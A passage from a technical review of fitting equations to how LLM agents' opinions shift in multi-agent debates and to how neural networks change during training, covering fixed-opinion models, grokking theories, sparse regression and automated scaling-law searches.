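Probine and colleagues tested eight combinations of these terms. They ran debates about climate change, vaccines and gun control, each among 30 copies of one small open model. The model was Llama 3.1 or Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters, or Gemma 3, with 4 billion. Each agent received one of five stances, from complete opposition to strong belief, and a randomly generated network determined whose posts it could read. Some networks had evenly scattered connections, some had a few very well-connected agents, and some had separate communities.

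On each turn, an agent read up to ten of its neighbors' posts, wrote a private justification of its position, and then wrote a post. The prompt always restated the agent's assigned stance. Because agents posted at random times, the researchers divided each debate into about ten steps and scored each agent's last post in each step. An agent that did not post during a step kept its previous score.

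For each model and topic, the equations were fitted to 24 debates and tested on eight others. The table shows the error in the predicted average opinion, added up over each debate and averaged over the eight test debates.

| Model and topic | DeGroot | With first and fixed opinions | The same, without neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, climate | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, gun control | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
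| Gemma, vaccines | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Llama, climate | 1.53 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Llama, gun control | 2.87 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Llama, vaccines | 1.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, climate | 1.27 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen, gun control | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, vaccines | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the fixed opinion. Adding only attachment to the first opinion changed the DeGroot error by less than 1%. Then adding the fixed opinion reduced the error by 14% to 88%, with the largest reduction for Llama on vaccines. The reduction was also 88% when 60 Llama agents discussed vaccines.

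Giving extra weight to similar opinions reduced the error by up to 15% in equations without a fixed opinion, but made almost no difference in equations with one. Varying γ across its whole range changed the fitting error by at most about 1%, so the data hardly determine how strongly agents favor similar opinions.

The researchers also tried a separate influence weight for every connection in the network. This fitted the training debates slightly better but brought little or no improvement on new ones. For Llama's debates on climate, it raised the error in the average opinion from 0.25 to 0.31.

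For Llama on climate, with the statement that human activities cause climate change, the fitted equation was

z_i(t+1) = 0.653z_i(t) + 0.018n_i(t) + 0.020z_i(0) + 0.208.

The constant is the fixed opinion, 0.675, times its weight, 0.309. In a group whose first scores average zero, an agent that starts at −1 ends at about 0.6 under this equation, and one that starts at 1 ends at about 0.7. It therefore predicts that an agent told to reject the statement completely will soon support it almost as strongly as an agent told to believe it. Under DeGroot's equation with balanced influence, both would end near zero.

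Leaving out the neighbors raised the error in the average opinion by no more than about 4%, but the agents may still have influenced each other. All 30 were copies of the same model, so the neighbors' average soon moved toward the same fixed opinion, and the regression could hardly separate the neighbors' influence from the pull toward that opinion. Scripted neighbors that kept arguing for the opposite side would separate the two effects.

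The equations were worse at predicting how much opinions varied. Adding the fixed opinion increased the error in the predicted variance in all nine cases, by 6% to 21%. The equation has no random term and pulls every agent toward the same opinion, so its predicted opinions are probably too uniform.

### What the fixed opinion might be

Probine and colleagues warn against reading b as the model's real opinion, because b may combine the model's views with effects of the prompts, habits of language and properties of the scoring method.

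The scoring method is especially suspect because it was applied to two kinds of text. Until an agent had posted, its score came from its prompt, such as "I am a social media user who is completely opposed". Later scores came from its posts, which are longer and argue a case. If the scorer gives opposed posts higher values than opposed prompts, the recorded opinions will rise when the agents start posting, even if no agent changes its mind. The regression would attribute that rise to the fixed opinion.

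The researchers compared the scorer's ratings with their own for 100 posts about climate by Llama agents and found a moderate correlation. The scorer recognized posts that strongly agreed with the statement but was less reliable for skeptical ones, some of which are subtle. One skeptical post, written in the vocabulary of mainstream climate science, cited a study linking carbon dioxide to El Niño and concluded that natural variability "may play a larger role" in temperature changes.

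The weights also depend on how the researchers divided time. Suppose an agent posts in 35% of steps, always with a score of b, and keeps its old score in the other steps. The regression will give a weight of 0.65 to the agent's own previous opinion and 0.35 to the fixed opinion, close to the values for Llama, even though the agent's previous post never affects what it posts next. Probine and colleagues accept that the size of the weight on an agent's own opinion is an artifact of the chosen time scale.

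Random scoring errors also shrink that weight, and because the weights must add up to 1, the weight on the fixed opinion may grow by the same amount. But errors that average zero cannot change the average of a whole group, so they don't explain the 88% improvement.

Dhayalkar's experiment provides evidence that models tend to shift their answers on their own, even when nobody scores any text. He tested eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In each run, he wrote an earlier answer, such as 35%, into the chat history, added a message giving another agent's answer, and measured the model's new answer. He combined seven starting values, seven peer values, four styles of message and 45 statements, some true, some false and some unsettled. The models changed their answers even in control runs without a message from a peer.

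Under DeGroot's equation, the new answer must lie between the agent's old answer and its peer's. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of answers fell outside that range. Many of these moved in the same direction as the model's answers in the control runs. Excluding those answers, the share was 4% to 38%.

When the two answers differed by at least 30 percentage points, the agent moved away from its peer in 5% to 24% of cases. Dhayalkar calls this active repulsion and points out that no averaging rule with positive weights on the agents' opinions can produce it. A fixed opinion could produce some of it, however. Suppose an agent at 0.5 hears from a peer at 0.8, and its own fixed opinion is 0.1. With weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, it moves to

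0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.45.

The agent moves away from the peer even though the peer's opinion has a positive weight.

The pull can reflect knowledge or a tendency to agree. When two Llama 3.1 agents exchanged answers, their average answer rose by 0.19 on true statements and fell by 0.09 on false ones. With the smallest Qwen2.5 model, it rose by 0.23 on true statements and 0.25 on false ones. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, groups using that Qwen model became confident that the false statements were true, whatever the network. The style of the messages also affected the end point, so b depends on the model, the topic and the message style.

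### Why some studies find that the classical equations fit

Yazici and colleagues found that DeGroot's equation predicted one feature of their discussions well and another badly. They ran 20 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash for 80 rounds on topics such as Bitcoin and veganism. They prompted each agent to give its own previous opinion a set weight, usually 60% or 80%, with the rest divided equally among its neighbors, so they could calculate the equation's predictions without fitting any parameters.

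Disagreement shrank exponentially, at about the predicted speed. But the final opinions differed from the predicted ones by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the equation correctly predicted whether agents ended up for, neutral or against 32% of the time, no better than chance. Groups tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favor of veganism, even when most agents had started with the opposite view.

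A weak pull toward a fixed opinion would explain both results. In a network where DeGroot's equation halves disagreement every 3.1 rounds, adding a fixed opinion with a weight of 0.05 shortens the halving time only slightly, to 2.5 rounds. But over 80 rounds, it removes 98% of the influence of the group's starting average.

He and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that some models follow the classical equations closely. Five copies of a model discussed Noah for 20 rounds. The squared errors of DeGroot's equation added up to 0.009 with DeepSeek V3 and 1.10 with Mistral Large. The researchers measured these errors on the same data they used for fitting, and the equation had 20 free weights for 95 recorded changes. A group that has reached agreement and stays there also fits DeGroot's equation perfectly, whatever the weights, so a low error may mean only that the agents agreed early.

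Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, ran a stricter test. Groups of four to eight agents answered multiple-choice questions and stated their probability for each option over ten rounds. The researchers fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to the rounds up to round 7 and predicted the last three. Across six language models and two sets of questions, R² ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. But beliefs usually settled within ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round 7 might also score well.

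Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree:

- **Reminders of the first opinion.** He and colleagues kept the first opinion in the prompt when they tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and found an average weight on it of 2% to 18%. Probine and colleagues repeated the assigned stance at every turn, yet the weight never exceeded 4%. Reminders alone are therefore not enough to make that model fit.
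- **Group size.** The favorable results come from groups of at most eight agents, and the unfavorable ones mostly from groups of 12 to 60. But Dhayalkar found large departures from averaging in exchanges between just two agents, so size is unlikely to be the main reason.
- **Measurement.** Scoring errors may exaggerate the fixed opinion in debates, but Dhayalkar's results don't depend on a text scorer.

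Two other differences seem more important, one of which is what each study tested. An equation can predict the next step well and still miss the end point, because small errors in the same direction add up over many steps. In Dhayalkar's groups of 12 real agents, DeGroot's equation made reasonable one-step predictions, but with one Qwen model it predicted that the agents' belief in a false statement would rise, when it actually fell.

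The two studies also differ in where the first opinions came from. In the experiments of Abedini and colleagues, ordinary agents first answered each question on their own. Copies of the same model will often start from the same answer, which is already the model's own opinion, so attachment to the first opinion and a pull toward a fixed opinion predict nearly the same thing. Probine and colleagues assigned the first opinions, so the two terms made different predictions, and the pull toward a fixed opinion proved far more useful. Rerunning the multiple-choice experiment with randomly assigned first answers would show whether the Friedkin–Johnsen model still fits.

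### Drift within a single conversation

The drift equation of Dongre and colleagues, D(k+1) − D(k) = a + b × D(k), describes a single agent but has the same form as a pull toward a fixed opinion. Here b is the slope of a fitted line, and the level −a/b corresponds to the fixed opinion. Judging by their scale, the published fits appear to come from an eight-turn writing task in which a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while new instructions pushed it toward a more personal style.

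| Model | Reminders of the rules | Slope b | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force that returns the conversation to equilibrium. But the share of a disturbance that survives to the next turn is 1 + b, and in four of the six fits this is close to zero, or at most a quarter in size. If D were drawn at random around a constant average at every turn, independently of earlier turns, the slope would be about −1 and the line would explain about half of the variance in the changes. The results for GPT-4.1 and the larger Llama model without reminders match this random scatter, with the line explaining 49% of the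 variance.

In that case the equation forecasts the same value whatever happened on the previous turn, so it adds nothing to a plain average. With a slope closer to zero, the forecast would depend on how far the last turn was from equilibrium. A trend line can't make such a forecast either, because it depends only on time.

The smaller Llama model with reminders has a slope of −2.44, so a deviation of 1 from equilibrium becomes −1.44 on the next turn and about 2.1 on the one after. The fitted equation therefore moves away from its equilibrium. The sample is probably too small for any of these slopes to mean much. The published rank correlations are all values that seven data points can produce, which suggests that each fitted line uses only the seven changes in an eight-turn series.

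The experiments show that drift did not keep growing over these short conversations, and that reminders can help. In a more realistic test, language models played customers with a goal, such as changing a flight, and received reminders of it at turns 4 and 7. The average divergence fell by 6% to 12% in the three models tested. Another language model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale.

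These averages don't establish Dongre and colleagues' conclusion that reminders lower the equilibrium. The estimated equilibrium rose for the larger Llama model in the writing task. A reminder could also lower divergence for one turn and then wear off, and they report that drift sometimes resumed. They could distinguish a temporary drop from a lower equilibrium by giving a single reminder in many copies of the same conversation and measuring divergence on each following turn.

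### Attractor states

An attractor is a state or region toward which a system moves from many starting points. The fixed opinion is an attractor on a one-dimensional scale. Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in the full text of debates between models, encoding each reply as 384 numbers. Their candidate attractors are the regions where each model's replies settled when it debated a copy of itself.

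One statistic offered as evidence that these regions are separate is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies. Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as a sign of separation, but the result always exceeds 1 because the distance already includes the spread of both models. Two models with identically distributed replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Repeating the debates gave better evidence. Selected models returned to similar regions in three runs, and models still moved apart when nobody assigned them a side.

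Questionnaire answers after each turn showed a similar pattern for stance. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level, as an equation with a model-specific fixed opinion predicts. Grok 4.1 was more supportive of the statements, and Claude Haiku was below the midpoint. But when different models argued assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to become more neutral whichever side they argued, while Grok stayed strongly supportive.

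The debates between different models also test whether models simply average each other. On average, the distance between two models' final replies was 24% smaller than when each had debated a copy of itself. The distance between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano shrank by 68%, but Grok and Gemini Flash ended up slightly farther apart. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way toward its partners' usual regions, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%.

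The final replies typically lay off the line between the two models' usual regions, by about 0.8 times the distance between those regions. Simple averaging predicts that they would lie on the line. Some of this deviation must be ordinary variation, since any new reply will differ from an old one in many of the 384 dimensions. Repeated debates between copies of one model would show how much of the deviation is ordinary variation.

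Ko and Geiping did not fit an equation, but their figures allow a rough test of one. Suppose each model balances a pull toward its own region against a pull toward its partner, and a single number describes how easily it moves. Two models that pull each other equally must then have the same number, so they should have equal advantages over any third model. Claude Haiku and Qwen 3.5 pulled each other almost equally, with a difference of only 0.04. Their advantages over other models were:

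| Partner | Claude Haiku's advantage | Qwen 3.5's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 0.26 | 0.23 to 0.26 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Nemotron | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 0.21 |

The prediction holds for Grok and roughly for Gemini Flash, but for the other two models, Claude Haiku's advantage is about twice as large as predicted. Unless sampling error explains the gap, a model's influence depends on its partner and can't be described by one number.

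Ko and Geiping summarize one of the best-known cases of a possible attractor, from a 2025 Anthropic report. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. Regularly ending in the same place is not enough to establish an attractor, because the same model and opening could produce the same path without any tendency to return to it. A direct test would insert several unrelated messages after the conversation has settled. If the conversation has reached an attractor, it should return there after a small enough disturbance, which a trend line would give no reason to expect. A fitted equation should also predict how many turns the return will take.

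## Equations for how neural networks change during training

Engineers already know the rule that updates a network's parameters, so the open question is whether the few numbers people use to follow a training run have an equation of their own. Common ones are the loss (the error that training reduces), the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters) and how strongly the network has learned some feature. These numbers can have their own equation only if they form a closed system, meaning that their present values determine how they change next.

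### A network whose equation is known

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved a case in which one number is enough. Their network multiplies its input by two weight matrices and does nothing else. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the task splits into components, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs with some strength s. The network learns a component through a weight p in the first layer and a weight q in the second, so the strength learned so far is a = pq. For suitable starting weights and very small training steps,

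τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq),

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. By the product rule, da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a)/τ. If the layers are balanced, so that p = q, then p² + q² = 2a and

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ.

The learned strength stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. Strong components rise before weak ones. In a test with 32 input patterns, this equation closely matched a simulated linear network that started from small random weights. It also roughly matched a nonlinear network, though Saxe and colleagues warn that the match probably depends on the task.

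With s = 3 and τ = 1, the equation is da/dt = 6a − 2a². Exact measurements during the rise would give:

| a | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| da/dt | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

With the library {1, a, a², a³}, these five rows determine all four coefficients, and SINDy recovers the true equation at any threshold below 2. Dividing each rate by a gives 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which lie on the line 6 − 2a.

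Once a is close to 3, every library column is almost constant, so the moment matrix has eigenvalues close to zero. Three equations with two terms each then give nearly the same rates, although they describe very different training runs:

| Equation for da/dt | Rate at a = 2.95 | Time to rise from 0.01 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6a − 2a² (true) | 0.295 | 0.95 |
| 18 − 6a | 0.300 | 0.11 |
| 3a − a³/3 | 0.293 | 1.72 |

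A 2% error in the measured rates would hide the difference. The second equation predicts that learning starts at full speed with no plateau, and the third predicts a plateau almost twice as long as the real one. Data from the early plateau, in turn, barely constrain what happens later. Below a = 0.01, the term −2a² changes the rate by at most 0.3%, so a fit may well return a rate of 6a, which would make a grow forever.

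The informative part of the run can be short. At a learning rate of 0.001, the climb from 10% to 90% of the final strength takes about 730 steps, so a researcher who saves the network every thousand steps could miss most of the climb.

### When the tracked numbers are not enough

The one-variable equation depends on the balance between layers. If p = 1 and q = 0.1, so that a = 0.1, the strength grows at a rate of 2.93, compared with 0.58 in a balanced network with the same a. Training leaves p² − q² unchanged in this model, so the imbalance is constant within a run. A model fitted to pooled runs with different imbalances therefore needs p² − q² as a state variable in addition to a.

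The loss is usually a worse state variable than the learned strengths of the network's components. For example, a network learning two components of strengths 3 and 1 might have the loss ½(3 − a₁)² + ½(1 − a₂)², where a₁ and a₂ are the strengths learned so far. When a₁ = 3 and a₂ is almost 0, the loss is close to 0.5 and barely changes. When a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, the loss is also 0.5 but is falling at a rate of 4, so an equation in the loss alone cannot predict both rates.

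Earlier values of a logged number can sometimes supply the missing information, as they did for the agent with a hidden memory. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) grouped successive values of one log into vectors and estimated how many dimensions those vectors fill. When they recorded one neuron of a trained network that produced a repeating motion, the estimate was close to the correct value of one. But the estimate relies on repeated visits to the same region, and a training run may pass through a region only once.

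Their results also show that a single log can be ambiguous. Freezing most of an image classifier's layers and setting half of its weights to zero both lowered the estimated dimension of the weight norm, even though freezing concentrated the updates in fewer directions and removing weights spread them over more. The estimate gave advance warning of 22 out of 23 sudden spikes in the loss, but a much simpler measure of the loss curve's jaggedness caught all 23 with the same rate of false alarms.

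### Momentum, schedules and minibatch noise

Practical training methods add further state variables. With momentum, each update carries over part of the previous one, so a run can overshoot a = 3 and come back. It passes the same value of a twice, moving in opposite directions. An equation in a alone cannot describe this, so the state must also include the velocity. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of past gradients and one of their squares, so its state has three numbers per parameter.

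A learning-rate schedule makes the equation depend on time. If the engineer halves the learning rate, 6a − 2a² becomes 3a − a². For plain gradient descent, the researcher can correct for this by measuring time as the sum of the learning rates so far, or by treating the learning rate as an input. But if every run follows the same schedule and starts from similar weights, the learning rate falls as a rises, and the regression may attribute the slowdown to a. The researcher needs runs with different schedules to separate the two effects.

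Most training also computes each update from a small random batch of data. This randomness is process noise, since each update changes all later steps, and it can produce behavior that a noise-free equation rules out. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trapped a small three-layer linear network in a state where it had learned only one of two features. The network would have stayed there without noise, but with noise it escaped after about 5,500 epochs (passes through the data). A network with ordinary random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs.

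Ersoy and Wiesner predicted that the logarithm of the escape time would be linear in batch size divided by learning rate, by analogy with a particle that heat shakes out of a hollow. A straight line fitted the results with an R² of 0.991 over a tenfold range of learning rates. The batch size was always 64, so the experiment did not test the predicted effect of batch size. The slope implied a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the height calculated along the easiest path out. They attribute this gap to the network's 170 dimensions. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the form of the law, but weaker evidence that the theory can predict its coefficients.

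### Sparse regression on training runs

Direct uses of SINDy on training runs are still rare. The clearest example is *Learning Gradient Flow*, in which Norman, Maute and colleagues (2026) aim to save computation. They run ordinary training for some steps, fit polynomial equations to the recorded parameters, use the equations to update the parameters for a while, then return to ordinary training and repeat the cycle. For Adam, they use its known update formulas and fit only the gradient as a function of the parameters.

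Four of their five problems come from engineering and involve no neural network. The fifth is a small network with 825 parameters that computes how an elastic block twists. They recorded 35 training steps, used the fitted equations for the next 15, and repeated this cycle. After 2,000 epochs, the energy that training was meant to minimize was −7.60, compared with −7.79 for Adam alone. With random batches containing 4% of the usual points, it was −7.39 after 3,000 epochs, compared with −7.62 for Adam alone. The method avoided 30% of the gradient calculations but gave slightly worse results.

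The forecasts worked only over a short range. When Norman and colleagues ran the equations for 35 steps instead of 15, the equations kept increasing the energy, and Adam had to reverse the increase. They compared their method with the ordinary optimizer. Comparing it with repeating the latest update would show how much of the saving comes from the fitted equations.

These fits do not recover a readable law of training. Each of the 825 equations had 826 possible coefficients but only 35 rows of data, too few to determine a unique equation. The deletion threshold was only 0.00000001, and ordinary least squares gave similar results on most of the problems. Norman and colleagues say they are not concerned with interpretability. They also refit the equations in every cycle, so no equation covers a whole run.

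One of the engineering problems, designing the shape of a solid structure, came closer to a compact description. The researchers reduced its 13,824 variables to two and fitted linear equations to these. From 20 recorded steps, the equations could forecast the next 50 well enough to reach nearly the same design as ordinary gradient descent. Some optimization runs therefore have simple short-term dynamics, but this one did not train a neural network.

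SINDy also has a version for random systems. Boninsegna, Nüske and Clementi (2017), in *Sparse learning of stochastic dynamic equations*, proved that this version finds the correct equation with unlimited data, and used cross-validation to choose the number of terms. It would be a natural choice for modeling training with minibatch noise, but they tested it on simulated diffusion.

Symbolic regression has been more useful for inventing training methods than for describing training. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026) reports update formulas that beat the best tuned standard method in 25 of 30 combinations of task and network. These formulas specify how to change the parameters, but they do not predict how the loss or a learned feature will change over the run.

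### Comparing runs with linear operators

Koopman analysis looks for functions of the state that change linearly, even if the state itself does not. The two-layer network provides an exact example. If c = 3/a − 1, then da/dt = 6a − 2a² becomes

dc/dt = −6c.

The number −6 is an eigenvalue, which gives the rate at which c decays. In practice, researchers choose many functions of the recorded data, fit a matrix that maps the functions' values at one step to their values at the next, and compute its eigenvalues.

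Two systems that come to rest have the same eigenvalues if a smooth change of coordinates turns one into the other. Eigenvalues are therefore useful for comparing networks, because renumbering the neurons doesn't change them. But comparing eigenvalues ignores which terms the equations contain. All three equations in the table for a near 3 have the eigenvalue −6, so this method would treat them as equivalent.

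Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, first tested the method on two optimization procedures that mathematicians had already proved equivalent. To judge whether the procedures' eigenvalues differed, they randomly shuffled eigenvalues between the two sets and measured the distance between the shuffled sets. This distance was at least as large as the real one in 25% of the shuffles, so the method correctly found no clear difference. When they compared either procedure with a third that is not equivalent, no shuffle gave a distance as large as the real one.

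The results for neural networks are less clear. Redman and colleagues trained networks with 5, 10 or 40 hidden neurons to recognize digits, and concluded that the narrowest and widest train in fundamentally different ways. But 55% of the shuffles for that pair matched or exceeded the real distance, so the difference was not significant by this test. They found stronger evidence that two image classifiers, LeNet and ResNet-20, differ early in training, when at most 4% of shuffles matched the real distance. However, LeNet learned handwritten digits and ResNet-20 learned color photographs, so the difference may come from the data instead of the architecture.

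### Hidden regimes in training

A hidden Markov model describes training as a series of jumps between a few regimes, each with its own typical measurements. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen et al., 2023) fitted this model to 14 summary statistics of the weights, such as their norm and variance. For each task, it used 40 training runs that differed only in their random seeds. It fitted the model to 80% of the runs and used the rest to choose the number of regimes, with a penalty for complexity.

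All 40 training runs of an image classifier on a standard set of photographs passed through the same regimes in the same order. Runs that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, took several paths. On the fastest path, the weight norm first dropped by 1.68 standard deviations. Slower paths began with a smaller drop of 0.59 or a larger one of 2.08.

Hu and colleagues then used the share of time each run spent in each regime to explain how long it took to learn. They state that this isn't a forecast, because it uses the whole run. Using the whole run also makes part of the result unsurprising, since a run that learns late will usually have spent more time in the regimes that come before learning. Their more convincing evidence comes from changing the networks. When they removed two components that stabilize the image classifier, its runs began to take different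 paths. When they added stabilizing components to the networks learning addition, the delay before generalization shrank.

### Grokking: equations from theory

Grokking is delayed generalization. A network fits its training data early, performs poorly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. A useful equation would predict how long the delay lasts.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, derived one for a simple classifier. Its input contains one weak feature that always reveals the correct label and many random features that do not. The random features can still help it fit the training examples by coincidence. Let θ measure how much of the true feature the classifier has learned, from 0 to 1. When there are fewer random features than examples, the weights on the random features settle quickly, and θ then follows

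dθ/dt = qθ(1 − θ) − κθ,

in a suitably slowed unit of time. Here q is the share of the labels' variation that the random features cannot fit, and κ is the strength of weight decay (a small shrinkage of all weights at each step) divided by the strength of the true feature. Without weight decay, this is the same equation as for the balanced linear network, apart from its constants.

The equation predicts whether the classifier will ever generalize, which a trend line could not do. If κ is less than q, θ settles at 1 − κ/q, and otherwise it falls to zero. With 400 examples and 360 random features, q is about 0.1. For a true feature of strength 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 gives κ = 0.1, so the classifier should never generalize. In simulations, it did not generalize with that weight decay, but it did with weaker or no weight decay, at about the predicted times.

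The theory also explains when θ alone is enough to describe the state. While the weights on the random features are still settling, they are state variables too. Afterward, θ determines them and therefore the accuracy on new data. If the two factors whose product gives θ start out unequal, their imbalance is another state variable, and weight decay removes it only slowly. When the number of random features is close to the number of examples, some of their weights settle so slowly that accuracy lags well behind θ. Fitting SINDy to these simulations would be a good test, because the theory gives the terms and coefficients.

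Theories of larger networks leave more to be fitted. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, studied Adam and derived how the weight norm ρ at which a network first fits its training data depends on r, the learning rate divided by the batch size:

ρ² = ρ₀² + c₁r + c₂r², with c₁ negative and c₂ positive.

Experiments on two algebra tasks showed the predicted U-shaped curve as the learning rate varied. The constants depend on the task, so these results support the curve's shape more than any particular numbers.

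### Is the weight norm a state?

Researchers most often summarize grokking by the weight norm. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that, once a network fits its training data, training approximately minimizes the norm among solutions that fit equally well. The proof does not cover cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers and language models use. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) reports a case that the proof does not explain, in which a network trained without weight decay grokked while its norm was rising. Much later, its accuracy on new data collapsed, though the norm was still rising and the network still fitted its training data perfectly.

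In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) tested the norm more directly by intervening in training. They repeatedly saved the complete training state, including the states of the optimizer and the random number generator, during the long plateau of 70 runs on three tasks. They started several copies from each saved state, briefly raised or lowered the weight decay in each, and recorded how much earlier or later the copy generalized. This produced 239,260 altered runs.

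Early in the plateau, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent relation to how much the timing of generalization shifted. Later, stronger weight decay reliably made generalization happen earlier, and weaker weight decay delayed it. In the main task, the norm stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout, and its small movements were unrelated to the change in response. An equation in the norm alone would have to produce very different responses from nearly identical values, so it must be missing another variable.

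### Grokking: models fitted to data

Besides the hidden Markov models of Hu and colleagues, two studies fitted linear operators to grokking runs, but neither produced a short nonlinear equation. Redman and colleagues compared transformers (the type of network behind language models) that grokked with others whose weight norm they held constant, which prevented grokking. The eigenvalues of the fitted operators already differed in the first 100 training steps. But holding the norm constant changes the training rule from the first step, and that alone might explain the difference. Predicting which of several identically trained networks will grok would be a better test.

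In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition and tracked the probabilities that each network gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples. In each short window of training, they fitted a linear rule for how the distribution of these probabilities changes. At all three levels of weight decay, the rule's one-step predictions were more accurate than a forecast of no change. At the level where grokking was typical, the rule's relative error was 0.28, compared with 0.38 for the no-change forecast.

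The warning signal is a sudden worsening in how well a linear rule fits a window, which indicates that something about the training is changing. On 17 runs with new random seeds, the signal ranked a grokking run above a non-grokking one 93% of the time. It was less useful as an alarm. It caught four of the five grokking runs, typically about 1,070 steps in advance, but also went off in six of the 12 non-grokking runs. On a different set of seeds, the same alarm caught no grokking runs.

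Gning and Dohmatob's theoretical equation has terms with a clear meaning and predicts delays from the settings, but it describes a classifier far simpler than a transformer. The fitted linear rules work on transformers, but they do not show what the network is learning or predict what will happen after the alarm.

### Automated searches for scaling laws

A scaling law predicts the result of a training run from its size. A common form is

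L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the final loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. It compares finished runs instead of following one run over time, so it is not an equation of change. But searches for scaling laws face the same problem of choosing terms, and they come with demanding out-of-range tests.

*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on 30 such problems, built from the published results of real experiments. Each agent had to propose a formula, fit it to smaller runs, and predict the results of larger runs it could not see. When the agents received all the smaller runs at the start, their median R² ranged from 0.72 to 0.75, compared with 0.46 for a standard power law. That comparison favors the agents, because Meng and colleagues kept only problems on which the power law scored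 0.8 or less.

In a harder version, the agents had to choose which smaller runs to buy, each at a price based on the compute it required. The median R² fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, typically spent only 4% of what all the runs would have cost. Across all agents, the share of attempts that failed or predicted no better than a constant rose from 11% to 32%. Agents that bought every run did about as well as before, so the decline came from how agents chose their data.

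They tended to choose cheap runs, which are often not enough to distinguish rival formulas. For example, 2 + 8/√D and 10/D^0.37 differ by about 1% or less at D = 1, 2 and 4, but at D = 100 the first gives 2.8 and the second 1.8. Meng and colleagues also tested fixed rules for choosing runs, using the standard power law. Choosing runs spread from the cheapest to the most expensive in each group worked better than choosing the cheapest in every group.

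## How a well-fitting model can mislead, and how to test it

A fitted equation can predict a log well and still lead its user to false conclusions about the agent. An ordinary held-out test misses most of these mistakes, because the held-out data come from the same agents, inputs and conditions as the data used for fitting.

### A substitute term

Suppose an agent's stance responds to the length of a message and ignores its content. With l = 1 for a long message and l = −1 for a short one, it follows

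z(t+1) = 0.7z(t) + 0.2l(t).

In the log, supporters always write long messages and critics always write short ones. A researcher who records only whether each message was supportive (u = 1) or critical (u = −1) will find z(t+1) = 0.7z(t) + 0.2u(t). This equation predicts every step perfectly and suggests that arguments persuade the agent. A test with a short supportive message shows that this interpretation is wrong: if the agent starts at 0, the equation predicts a stance of 0.2, but the agent moves to −0.2.

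Researchers can test for this by separately varying the features that went together in the log. This catches only the substitutes they think of, so it also helps to test the model under a broader set of unfamiliar conditions. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such conditions. Nine language models investigated 80 simulated systems, choosing experiments within a limited budget and proposing programs to describe each system, while a separate routine fitted the coefficients. Each final program was then tested on predicting runs with unusual starting points or inputs, runs with new interventions, and runs several times longer than normal. For systems without built-in randomness, a program passed if its error stayed below a tenth of the system's own variation, even on the hardest of these groups.

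GPT-6 Astra passed the test on 48 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 on 38. On the 64 systems without randomness, they passed on 39 and 31 respectively. Nine conventional methods, including SINDy and PySR, passed on 14 of those 64 between them.

Of the 230 programs that passed, 224 had different terms from the true program. Many of these may be equivalent ways of writing the same rule, but at least one described a different mechanism. GPT-6 Astra's program for a simulated ecosystem was wrong about which population used up which resource, yet it passed with an error of 0.091. Hard tests rule out many wrong mechanisms, but more than one mechanism may still pass.

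### Inputs outside the sampled range

Now take an agent with two resting stances, 1 and −1:
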